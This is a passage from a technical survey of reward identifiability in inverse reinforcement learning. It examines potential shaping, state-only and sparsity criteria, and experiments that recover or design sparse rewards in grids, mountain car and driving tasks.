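None of the eight tied rewards looks like a goal, or like anything else one would want from a place. It therefore seems reasonable to accept only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action. A stricter rule accepts only rewards that are nonzero in a single state.

This rule can settle the matter without any help from sparsity. Suppose $R$ and $R'$ belong to the same class and both depend only on the state the agent is leaving. Then for every possible transition from $s$ to $s'$,

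$$\gamma\Phi(s') = R'(s) - R(s) + \Phi(s).$$

1. The right-hand side doesn't involve $s'$. All the states that can follow $s$ therefore have the same potential.
2. Call two states linked if there is some state that either of them can follow. Linked states have equal potentials, and so do states joined by a chain of links.
3. If chains of links join all the states, the potential is a constant $c$, and $R'(s) = R(s) - (1-\gamma)c$.
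4. If one of those states is terminal, $c$ must be zero and the two rewards are identical.

If the reward instead depends only on the state the agent enters, two states that share a successor have the same potential.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) bases its method on this result. The method splits its classifier's score into a part that depends only on the state and a shaping term that can absorb the potential. Fu, Luo and Levine tested it on random worlds with 16 states, where acting in one particular state gave a reward of 1. The method recovered this reward up to a constant. When the first part could also depend on the action, the method returned a shaped reward resembling the advantage.

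In the corridor, the goal and room 2 can both follow room 1, rooms 1 and 3 can both follow room 2, and rooms 2 and 4 can both follow room 3. Because of the wall, rooms 3 and 4 can both follow room 4. These pairs link all the states, and one state is terminal, so −1 per step is the only reward in its class that depends only on the room the agent is in before each move. The state-only rule therefore recovers the designer's reward, which has no zeros, in the case where minimising the count and minimising the total both failed.

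The bump into the wall matters because without it the agent always alternates between odd and even rooms, and only rooms of the same kind are linked. With $\gamma = 1$, giving the odd rooms a potential of 1 changes the reward from −1 per step to −2 in the odd rooms and 0 in the even ones. Cao and colleagues describe the same problem for any world in which the agent must visit groups of states in strict rotation. A grid where the agent has to move at every step is one example, because the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Adding a "stay" action to each cell removes the problem.

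Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also gives different results depending on whether that means the state the agent leaves or the one it enters, a convention that many designers would regard as a detail of the code. In the class of the ordinary goal reward, with four rooms and $\gamma = 0.9$, the only member that depends just on the state the agent leaves is a penalty of about 0.11 for every step. If the reward depends on the state entered instead, all the rooms must have the same potential $c$, while the goal's potential stays at zero. These members give $1 - c$ for arriving at the goal and $-0.1c$ for every other move, so they include the goal reward itself, when $c = 0$.

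Sparsity still determines $c$ in this family. The count gives $c = 0$, which is the goal reward, and the total gives $c = 1$, which is the familiar step penalty, here 0.1 for each of the seven other moves.

In a world without terminal states where everything is linked, sparsity determines only the constant. Minimising the count makes the most common value zero, and minimising the total makes the median zero. If a designer gives a reward of 1 in every state except the one where the machine is broken, both measures will usually return −1 for the broken state and 0 elsewhere. The choice doesn't affect behaviour, and most readers would understand either version.

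The proof assumed that the reward must depend only on the state for each individual outcome. Behaviour reveals less than this when outcomes are random, because it depends only on expected rewards. Suppose one action leads from $s$ to X for certain and another leads to W or Y with equal probability. Potentials of 0 for W, 1 for X and 2 for Y change the expected reward of both actions by the same amount, so nothing in the expert's choices rules them out, even though W, X and Y are linked. Kang gives the condition that one needs instead: a potential whose expected next value is the same for every action in each state must be constant. (Linking is enough in deterministic worlds.)

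### Wishes about actions and routes

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state assumes that the designer cares only about where the agent is, but people also care about what it does. Suppose an agent can reach the shop by car or on foot, and the designer wants it to walk. The two actions lead from the same starting state to the same end state but should get different rewards. Shaping changes both rewards by the same amount, so no reward in the class depends only on the state. A search for one will fail, but the designer will be able to see that it failed.

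The search can also succeed when it should have failed. Suppose the designer of the four-room corridor has only one wish, that the agent should not hit the wall, and writes −1 for the bump and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards that depend on the state being left, the equations from the four rooms are

$$0 = 0.9\,\Phi(2), \quad \Phi(1) = \Phi(3), \quad \Phi(2) = \Phi(4), \quad 0.9\,\Phi(3) = -1 + 0.9\,\Phi(4).$$

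The equations have exactly one solution, $\Phi(2) = \Phi(4) = 0$ and $\Phi(1) = \Phi(3) \approx -1.11$. The state-only member gives about +1.11 in rooms 1 and 3 and −1 in rooms 2 and 4, so a reader would infer that the designer wanted the agent to be in odd-numbered rooms. Counting non-zero entries identifies the intended reward here, because the single penalty for the bump is the only member with one non-zero entry.

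For any reward in the corridor, not just that penalty, the four equations determine the four potentials, so every class has a state-only member. Finding one is therefore no evidence that the designer was thinking about states. A count by Cao and colleagues helps show when it would be evidence. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the behaviour of a noisy expert fixes $n(k-1)$ of the reward's $nk$ numbers and leaves $n$ free. Requiring the same reward for all actions in each state imposes $n(k-1)$ conditions on those $n$ free numbers. These conditions can often be met by chance with two actions and a terminal state, but usually not with five actions, where a state-only member would be a fairly striking coincidence unless the designer had written one.

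Fu and colleagues give an example in which equivalent rewards can be attached to actions or to the states they lead to. From S, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ to state B, and the agent returns to S from either. At $\gamma = 1$, a reward of $+1$ for leaving A and $-1$ for leaving B is equivalent to a reward of $+1$ for choosing $a$ and $-1$ for choosing $b$. Both rewards have two non-zero entries whose absolute values sum to 2, so they are equally sparse. Only the first satisfies the state-only rule. Fu and colleagues point out that if the two actions swap destinations, the second reward leads the agent to B repeatedly.

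That is a fault if the designer wanted the agent to be in A. But if $a$ means "ask before proceeding" and $b$ means "guess", the designer would want the agent to take $a$ wherever it leads. The two rewards are equally sparse, so choosing between them requires knowing what the actions mean.

Goals about routes cause the same difficulty. A goal such as "visit the pharmacy before the bank" depends on the order of states, so a reward on the current state can express it only if the state includes a record of where the agent has been. Adding that record turns each history into a separate state, which makes many transitions irreversible, and the state-only rule has the most trouble with irreversible transitions.

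### One-way doors

In the fork, requiring the reward to be on a single state hardly narrows the choice. If the agent earns the reward on entering a state, all five single-entry rewards qualify, provided B ends in its own terminal state. The reward can then be on $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$, the goal, or the state where B ends. If the agent earns the reward on leaving a state, "start A" and "avoid B" no longer qualify, because both depend on which action the agent takes at S, but rewards on $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ still do. These three states are not linked, since each can only be followed by the next. Kang notes that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the linking condition.

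A single irreversible step in a large world is enough to create the same problem as a fork with one narrow path. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it may give up and end the episode with nothing. One cell of the hall leads to an airlock, which opens only into a laboratory, and the agent cannot go back from there. The goal is a cell in the laboratory that the agent can enter from two neighbouring cells. There is no discounting, and every episode eventually ends.

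The goal reward has two non-zero entries of 1. If the airlock and every cell of the laboratory have a potential of 1, and the hall has a potential of 0, the reward for each entrance to the goal changes to $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The rewards for moves within the laboratory, moves within the hall and giving up don't change. The reward for entering the airlock changes to $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, which makes it the only non-zero entry.

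| | Count | Total | Sits on one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Reward for entering the airlock | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The airlock reward is sparser by either measure and passes the test for goal-likeness just as well, even though the designer wanted a sample from the laboratory. The linking argument shows why the test can't identify the intended goal. With rewards for entering a state, potentials must agree between states that share a successor. The hall cells share successors with one another, as do the airlock and laboratory cells, but no state on one side of the airlock's entrance shares a successor with a state on the other, so the potential can jump at the entrance.

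Discounting helps if the agent still has decisions to make behind the door. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same potentials give a reward of $-0.1$ to every move in the laboratory that doesn't reach the goal. Other potentials can remove some of these penalties but not all of them, because the moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells can both have zero reward only if both cells have zero potential. The reward can therefore no longer be confined to the airlock. In the fork, the agent has no decisions left after choosing A, so the reward can be moved all the way back to S at any discount factor.

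Irreversible steps of this kind are common in ordinary tasks, such as signing a contract, breaking an egg, or passing an entrance exam whose result is permanent. Each can be necessary for what comes later, and a reward for any of them can seem to fully describe what the person wanted.

### Sparse rewards as a defect

Some recent work treats sparse rewards as something to avoid. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses through mistakes, and keep all the rewards that respect every limit. They object that the remaining set includes "degenerate or sparse rewards" that cannot be used to distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour.

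Their example is a reward with the same positive value everywhere, which is as far from sparse as possible when counting non-zero entries. In a world without terminal states, though, the potential $k/(1-\gamma)$ turns a constant reward $k$ into zero everywhere, so the sparsest member of its class has no non-zero entries. The complaint is therefore fair against anyone who looks for the sparsest reward among all those that fit the data, because the zero reward fits any behaviour and is always the sparsest.

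This concern matters less within a single shaping class, because all its members rank policies the same way. If any member distinguishes good behaviour from bad, the sparsest one does too. The danger arises earlier, when a method uses a sparsity penalty to choose the class.

Kim and colleagues propose several remedies. One requires actions that no demonstrator took to be strictly worse than optimal. Another adds known differences in performance between demonstrators as constraints. From the rewards that remain, they select the one that maximises the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy. Their experiments used 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the truly optimal policy's normalised loss of return under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043.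 With a standard maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The researchers didn't compare their selection rule with a search for the sparsest member of a class, so these results mostly support using the constraints and the return gap to choose between classes.

The gap rule is also closer to sparsity than it looks. Their rewards have to be non-negative and add up to 1, so the total is fixed. When the demonstrators are optimal, maximising the gap for a fixed total is the same, apart from scale, as minimising the total for a fixed gap. In the fork, take a demonstrator who always chooses A and a baseline that chooses A or B with equal probability, and let all rewards stop when the episode does. The gap is half of

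$$r_A + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 + 0.729\,r_3 - r_B,$$

and the largest coefficient belongs to $r_A$. The rule therefore puts the entire reward on choosing A. It separates the demonstrator from the baseline as sharply as possible, and it returns a reward with one non-zero entry that gives the agent nothing for reaching the goal.

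## Experiments on recovering a sparse reward

In theory, a search for sparsity should find a goal reward in an open grid but can fail where the agent cannot turn back. The relevant experiments mostly use small simulated worlds in which the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves. This makes recovery easy to check, but it also means the experimenters decided in advance whether the true reward would be sparse.

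### Grids with a known reward

Jenner and Gleave ran the most direct test in 2022. They shaped a known reward with a potential, then minimised the total to see whether this recovered the original. They used two 10 × 10 grids in which the agent can stay put or move in four directions, so a reward has 500 entries. In Goal, the reward is 1 on a single corner square and 0 everywhere else. In Path, the reward favours one diagonal route to the goal. They tested three kinds of potential: the distance to the goal in horizontal and vertical steps, the negative of that distance, and random potentials.

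In the Goal grid, the search turned all three disguised rewards back into something close to the original and left the undisguised original largely unchanged. Closeness here is judged by eye from heatmaps, not measured with a numerical score.

The three disguises test the search more than the sparsity rule. All disguised versions of a reward belong to the same shaping class, so they have the same sparsest member. The total is also convex when the potential is a table, so a search that works properly will reach the same lowest total from any starting point. The experiments therefore test the rule once in Goal and once in Path.

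Goal was sparse by construction, and the earlier calculation for a grid of this size predicts that minimising the total will find such a reward unless the goal ends the episode and the agent is extremely patient. The result still carries some information. Suppose the true reward were 500 random numbers. Each of the 100 free potentials can typically set one entry to zero, so the sparsest member of the class would have about 400 non-zero entries, and minimising the total would find one with about that many. An output with a fifth of its entries at zero is therefore what a random reward would produce, but an output with nearly all of them at zero would be extremely unlikely unless the class contained a very sparse reward to begin with.

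The Path reward is dense, and the search approximately recovered it too. Jenner and Gleave remark that its total is fairly high, though lower than the totals of the disguised versions. Minimising the total can return a dense reward, as the corridor with a penalty for every step showed. With $\gamma = 1$ and no terminal state, shaping can't change the sum of the rewards for moving between two neighbouring cells and back. If the two rewards don't have opposite signs, their absolute values already add up to the least that sum allows. Shaping also can't change the rewards for staying put or bumping into a wall. So a reward has the smallest total in its class, however dense it is, if no pair of moves back and forth between neighbouring cells has rewards of opposite signs.

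It may share that minimum with others, as the step charges did. The logarithmic penalty favours uneven versions, since rewards of 2 and 0 give a penalty of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while 1 and 1 give $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. This might be why minimizing the logarithmic penalty returned a slightly less symmetric Path reward than minimizing the total did.

Jenner and Gleave also tried a cost that penalises changes in reward from one step to the next. On the grids, this cost also turned the disguised rewards into simple ones. So part of the success comes from favouring simplicity in general, and the grid experiments don't show that sparsity is the right kind of simplicity to favour.

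### Learned rewards

Jenner and Gleave then repeated the test on learned rewards. They trained some by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on expert demonstrations, and others on comparisons between segments of behaviour, using the true reward instead of a human to judge each comparison.

The search helped much less. The rewards learned from comparisons were still very noisy, although the goal square was usually a little easier to see than before. The adversarial rewards were further from the true reward, and shaping couldn't make them match it. Jenner and Gleave concluded that the learned rewards contained real errors and weren't just more complicated equivalents of the true reward.

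Counting free parameters supports this reading. If a learned reward is correct apart from independent errors of similar size on all 500 entries, the potential that best fits those errors has only 100 free parameters and removes, on average, a fifth of their total squared size. A potential chosen for sparsity can't remove more than that, so on average at least four fifths will remain. One should therefore expect a noisy heatmap from any learned reward with scattered errors, including one that would lead to the right behaviour.

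The true rewards here were the same Goal and Path rewards as before, so the failure comes mainly from the learning step. The failure still limits the use of the sparsity rule, since people who need to infer a reward usually have a learned one. Jenner and Gleave suggest that allowing a broader set of changes might remove more of the noise, but the cleaned-up reward might then no longer lead to the same behaviour if the dynamics changed.

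### Mountain car and the transitions it left out

Mountain car has infinitely many transitions, so they can't all be listed as they can for a grid. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time along an expert's runs, and they evaluated the cost function on transitions from the same distribution. The search therefore included none of the moves that the expert avoided.

As shown earlier, this kind of data always favours the advantage reward when the expert is optimal. In a deterministic world like mountain car, the expert doesn't have to be good, as long as it always takes the same action in the same state. Whatever the reward, setting $\Phi(s)$ to the return that this expert collects from $s$ makes the shaped reward zero on every step it takes. A flexible enough search would therefore reduce any reward to zero on those steps, whether it started from the true reward, a wrong one or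 pure noise.

Their search didn't reduce every reward to zero, probably because they kept the potentials simple. They report using linear potentials where these were sufficient. A linear potential can undo a linear disguise, but it generally can't reproduce the expert's return from every state, so it can't reach the all-zero solution. When they disguised the true reward with a linear potential, the search recovered it exactly, up to a constant shift. With a more complicated disguise, the recovered reward was simpler than the disguised one but didn't exactly match the true one, and the total did worse than the logarithmic cost.

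They treated the true reward in this task as sparse, so they hoped for a flat or nearly flat curve. But this choice of transitions tends to produce such a curve whatever the true reward is. The exact recoveries show that a restricted family of potentials can undo shaping by potentials from the same family, which is useful but weaker than the result on the grids.

Jenner and Gleave also trained two reward models on simulated preferences. The simulated judge used the true reward for the first model and the true reward shaped by the optimal value function for the second, to imitate people who already give credit for progress. Both models became simpler after the search, especially the second, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. Some noise remained, and they thought that shaping probably couldn't remove it, because the same method had given clean curves for disguised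 versions of the true reward.

That is probably right across all transitions. But if the expert is consistent, the argument above gives a potential that removes all the noise on the transitions they measured. The noise in their plots is what a small neural network couldn't fit. It may still indicate that the learned reward has errors, but its size depends on the network as well as on the reward.

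### Sparse rewards that teach

Devidze and colleagues started with a known reward, given only at a goal, so they weren't trying to recover one. Their method, ExpRD, trades sparsity against ease of learning by choosing a replacement reward under three requirements.

- *The right actions must still win.* They fix an optimal policy for the original reward. Under the new reward, this policy must beat every wrong action by at least as much as the mildest mistake in that state cost originally.
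- *Few states may carry reward.* Apart from the goal states, at most $B$ states may have a non-zero reward for any action.
- *Mistakes should show up early.* Among the rewards that remain, the method prefers those under which wrong actions already look bad to an agent that adds up only the next few rewards. They checked horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps.

The two-room corridor shows how the first requirement works. With a bonus of 0.09 for going from A to B, even an agent that looks only at its next reward would go the right way. But the bonus alone breaks the rule, because an agent in B could go back and collect it again, so going back would lose only $1 - 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.109$ instead of 0.19. A penalty of 0.081 for going back restores the loss to 0.19. Waiting in A now loses 0.099 instead of 0.09, which the rule allows but no potential could produce.

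Once the states that may carry reward are chosen, finding the best reward is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve efficiently. Choosing the states is harder. Devidze and colleagues use a greedy method that starts with only the goal, tries adding each remaining state in turn, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. With 48 non-goal states and $B = 5$, this means solving $48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230$ concave problems. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the greedy choice is guaranteed a certain fraction of the best possible score.

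Their first task was the four-room grid described earlier. Each action has a 10% chance of turning into a different one, the goal pays 10, and $\gamma = 0.95$. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists how many training episodes a standard learning agent needed to reach a given share of the full expected reward, averaged over 40 runs:

| Reward used in training | States with reward | Episodes to 25% | To 75% | To 95% |
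|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal reward | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Advantage reward | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-written subgoals | 6 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, same subgoals | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, 3 extra states | 4 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, 5 extra states | 6 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 9 | 48 | 90 |

The hand-written reward gave +1 for a correct action and −1 for any other at five plausible subgoals, chosen with a preference for doorways between rooms. Agents trained on it got stuck with a poor policy. ExpRD's constraints fixed this with the same five states, but agents reached 95% about 17 times as fast when ExpRD chose the states.

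The true reward was as sparse as possible by construction, and ExpRD was designed to move away from it, so its output doesn't test whether sparsity recovers a designer's reward. It does show what a reward can look like when someone makes it sparse for another reason. The greedy search selected the doorways without any input marking them as important. A reader who took sparsity as a sign of intent could easily conclude from the result that the designer cared about doorways.

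The second task, which involves a key, supports the same point. The agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, picks up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, and then has to reach the segment from 0.9 to 1, where moving right gives a reward of 10. Devidze and colleagues divided the line into 20 segments, which gives 40 simplified states because the agent may or may not have the key. Agents failed to learn the task from the original reward but learned it from the advantage reward and from ExpRD with five extra states. The ExpRD reward gave a large reward for picking up the key, while the original gave none.

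In later work the reward also depends on the learner. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the limit on the number of states and instead requires the reward to be constant over blocks of cells or over the branches of a small decision tree. It also updates the reward as the learner improves, so learners with the same goal received different rewards. On the same two kinds of task, this adaptive reward beat the fixed ExpRD reward, most clearly when the learners started out with different bad habits. The thesis adds a method in which the agent designs its own extra rewards, with bonuses for exploring, and needs no teacher who knows the optimal policy. The original reward in the 2024 experiments was again non-zero only at the goal, so these methods also start from a sparse reward and do not try to recover it.

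### Rewards that seldom change

A reward can be dense over states and actions and still be sparse in time, meaning that it changes at only a few time steps. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps $T$ and whose reward may change during that time. For example, the agent might explore, then look for water, then go home. They look for the reward that explains its behaviour with the fewest changes.

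The agent gets the usual bonus for unpredictability, so the rewards that explain its behaviour are those of the form

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')],$$

with $\nu_T = 0$. This is the log of the policy again, shaped by a potential $-\nu_t$ that may vary over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end.

1. Find the longest final stretch of time that a single unchanging reward can explain. Each candidate stretch requires solving a system of linear equations, and repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points keeps the number of candidates small.
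2. Record a switch where that stretch begins, and keep the values $\nu$ found there.
3. Treat the beginning of the stretch as the new end, and repeat until reaching the first step.

Minimising the number of non-zero entries of a reward is hard in general, but the number of switches is easy to minimise exactly. Switches come in order, and any part of an explainable stretch is also explainable, so extending each stretch as far back as possible gives the fewest switches.

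The proof also requires that the values $\nu$ at the end of a stretch don't affect whether a single reward can explain it. This is true, but the published argument changes the reward only at the last step, which would make the reward vary within the stretch. Potential shaping repairs the proof. To change the end values by $c(s)$, we add $c(s)$ to $\nu$ at every time in the stretch and replace $r(s,a)$ by $r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$. The new reward explains the same choices and still doesn't change over time.

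Assuming that a reward stays constant for a while also narrows down the reward itself. If the last two steps share a reward $r$, then

$$\log \pi_{T-1} = r - \nu_{T-1}(s), \qquad \log \pi_{T-2} = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{T-1}(s')] - \nu_{T-2}(s).$$

Subtracting the first from the second and comparing two actions in the same state leaves only the difference in the expected next value of $\nu_{T-1}$. If the dynamics satisfy Kang's condition, these differences determine $\nu_{T-1}$, and therefore $r$, up to a constant. This is similar to observing an expert under two discount factors, except that the time remaining varies instead of the discount.

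Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a windy 5 × 5 grid with five actions and 50 time steps. They drew 125 random numbers between 0 and 1 as the first reward and changed them at five random times, by larger amounts each time. The true reward was therefore dense at every moment and sparse in time by construction. They scored the recovered switch times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses:

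| Data | Score | Switches found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 runs | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 runs | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 runs | 0.393 | 1.1 |

These are averages over ten random rewards. The scores measure when the reward changed and not how accurately the algorithm recovered its values.

The error margins explain why a grid with only 25 cells needs so much data. With 200,000 runs, each cell gets about 8,000 visits on average at a given time step. At the confidence level Shehab and colleagues used, the log probability of an action that the agent takes 20% of the time is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. The first change adds at most 0.1 to any entry, so it can go undetected. With 8 million runs, the margin shrinks to about 0.02. The search never found more switches than there really were, because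 it looks for the simplest explanation and so merges stretches that it can't tell apart.

Their transfer test concerns a different assumption, that a few fixed features make up the reward at every time step and only their weights change. The true reward had two such features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell. It was sparse over cells by construction, but the method looked for few features and didn't try to make entries zero. They learned a reward in an open grid and then computed the best policy for it in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells where every action leaves the agent in place 80% of the time. The score is the log-likelihood of runs by an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better:

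| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| From an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From a standard method with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy from the open grid, reused | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The few-features reward closed about 94% of the gap between the old policy and the optimal one in the grid with barriers, and about 73% in the sticky grid. In the grid with barriers, both rival methods did worse than reusing the old policy. These results are good evidence that the choice among rewards that explain the same behaviour can matter, at least when the choice matches how the experimenters built the reward.

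### Where the sparsity came from

The experiments differ in what they made sparse and in what they counted as success:

| Experiment | True reward | What the method looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and Gleave, Goal | One rewarded square | Small total | Close match |
| Jenner and Gleave, Path | Dense | Small total | Approximate match |
| Jenner and Gleave, mountain car | Treated as sparse | Low sparsity cost on expert runs | Exact only for linear disguises |
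| Devidze and colleagues | Reward only at the goal | Fast learning with few rewarded states | A different reward |
| Shehab and colleagues, switches | Dense, with five changes | Fewest changes | Right times, given enough data |
| Shehab and colleagues, transfer | Two rewarded cells | Few features | Near-optimal behaviour |

Only Jenner and Gleave searched an ordinary potential-shaping class for a reward with sparse entries. When they or Shehab and colleagues recovered something sparse, they had built the sparsity in beforehand. These results show that the methods can find a hidden simple reward, which was not guaranteed. They don't show how often a designer's reward is simple.

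Path is an encouraging exception, but it is a single reward on a grid where the agent can turn back. A harder test would put a one-way door in front of the goal, like the airlock described earlier. Another would use an expert's data and include the moves the expert avoided.

Other recent work on inferring rewards doesn't use sparsity to choose among equivalent rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, for example, uses the convention about average rewards described earlier, which isn't meant to identify the reward the designer wrote. A sparsity rule is meant to identify that reward, so testing it would require rewards written by people who didn't know anyone would look for sparse ones.

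## Whether people's rewards and judgments are sparse

Published reward functions come close to such a test, because their authors wrote them to train agents and didn't expect anyone to reconstruct them. Checking whether they fit a sparsity rule requires knowing the rule's underlying assumption about the people who write rewards. We can state that assumption exactly for the total.

### The assumption behind the total

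Suppose a designer fills in the reward for each transition separately, drawing every number from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and its density is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|r|/b}$, where $b$ is the average size of a draw. Because the draws are independent, a whole reward function with $m$ entries has density

$$p(R) = \frac{1}{(2b)^m}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{b}\sum_t |R_t|\Big).$$

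Someone then watches the agent and wants the most probable reward in the shaping class.

1. Every member of the class makes the observed behaviour equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the observation therefore doesn't change how probable the members are relative to one another.
2. Shaping adds a linear function of the potentials, so one can compare densities within the class directly.
3. The factor in front is the same for all members, and the exponential is largest where $\sum_t |R_t|$ is smallest.

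So the most probable member is the one with the smallest total absolute reward. If the average size $b_t$ differs between transitions, each term in that total is weighted by $1/b_t$. A normal distribution would lead to least squares instead, and a density proportional to $(1+|r|)^{-k}$ would lead to minimizing the sum of $\log(1+|r|)$.

The preference is stronger when $b$ is smaller. In the two-room corridor, the advantage reward totals 0.28 and the goal reward totals 1, so the advantage reward is $e^{0.72/b}$ times as probable. This ratio is about 2 if $b = 1$ and more than 1,300 if $b = 0.1$.

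A Laplace distribution is an odd model of someone who writes goal rewards, since a draw from it is almost never exactly zero. The zeros appear only because one picks the most probable member of the equivalence class. The largest of 495 Laplace draws is typically about seven times the average size, while the largest of the 495 entries in the 10 × 10 grid's goal reward is about 250 times the average. A prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest widely would fit goal rewards better, and it leads to minimising the number of nonzero entries.

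### Many entries, few decisions

Independence is a more serious problem than the shape of the distribution. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) uses a task in which a van crosses a grid of roads. The reward is −1 for each move on white road, −2 for each move on brick, 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. These six numbers determine up to 400 entries on a 10 × 10 grid, so the entries are not independent, and nearly all of them are non-zero.

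Setting the penalty for brick at 3 instead of 2 is one decision by the designer, but it raises the total by 100 on a map with 100 brick transitions. Under the Laplace assumption, 100 separate draws would have had to produce the same number.

Designers mostly write rewards this way, by choosing a few events or features and deciding what each is worth. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), rewards for driving are commonly a linear combination of factors, with collisions and speed the most common terms for safety and efficiency. In symbols,

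$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_j w_j f_j(s,a,s'),$$

where $f_j$ measures feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Time is often one of the features, with the same value on every transition.

Group sparsity is a natural repair. One sorts the transitions into groups that a designer would reward or ignore together, and minimises

$$\sum_g \sqrt{n_g}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in g} R_t^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of transitions in group $g$. This cost favours setting whole groups to zero, but within a group it doesn't favour isolated zeros. In the undiscounted four-room corridor with −1 per move, eight rewards tied for the smallest count, and none of them looked like a charge for time. If all the moves form one group, the cost has a unique minimum, with −1 for every move except the last, which gets 0. That is almost what the designer wrote.

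In a stricter version, each feature has a single weight, and the sparsest member of the class is the one with the fewest non-zero weights. Suppose the features in the same corridor are "made a move" and "arrived at the goal". Without discounting, −1 per move is the only member with just one non-zero weight. These features can't express the advantage reward, which differs between moves towards the goal and moves away from it.

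At $\gamma = 0.9$, two members of the class have one weight each. One gives −1 per move, and the other gives +9 on arrival. A person might write either, which is an improvement on the earlier ties. To choose between them, we need to know how large designers usually make a per-move penalty relative to a reward for arriving.

The repair therefore needs a list of what the designer might have cared about and a typical size for each item. If the list omits an item, there may be no reward in the class that fits. In the undiscounted corridor, adding both "moved away from the goal" and "hit the wall" makes the advantage reward a candidate again. For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the terms in use into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, but says that researchers often formulate these categories poorly and haven't standardised them. So there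 is no ready-made list even for a task that many groups have studied.

### Rewards that researchers wrote for driving

The most detailed survey of hand-written rewards, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), also concerns driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 of the rewards contained shaping, in the broad sense of rewarding a way of driving instead of its results, that two more were arguable, and that four had none. The shaped rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These hints were aids to learning, but hardly anyone labelled them as such. Of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely, none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the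 hints preserved the best policy.

The survey gives the full reward function for ten of the 19 publications. All ten include a term that is non-zero at nearly every step, usually for speed, progress or elapsed time. Measured by the count of non-zero rewards, none of the ten is sparse, not even the two that contain no shaping. Those two are dense because of what their designers wanted. One subtracts 0.1 for each time step, a further 0.1 for accelerating, and a large amount for collisions.

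The other unshaped reward is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If every action lasts one step, a potential of −1 in all non-terminal states changes the reward for an ordinary step to

$$-0.01 + 0.99 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.$$

The only non-zero rewards left are those for the ways an episode can end. Getting across now earns 1.99, a collision −9.01 and running out of time +0.99. So the class of this dense reward contains a very sparse member, which a search could well return. A reader would probably wonder why the designer wanted to pay the car for running out of time. (Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits exist only to make training feasible, in which case they shouldn't count as real endings.)

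Recovering the rewards these designers wrote would not always recover their intentions. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. Driving has unusually many competing aims, so these proportions may not hold for simpler tasks.

### Trial and error

All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. The practice extends beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Booth and colleagues argue that a task's true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but that designers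 rarely train on it because agents learn slowly from it.

They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world. The agent should be free of hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure is 1 in the two combinations without hunger and 0 in the other two. The best reward from earlier work on a continuing version of the task has four non-zero numbers, including a milder penalty for hunger when the agent isn't thirsty.

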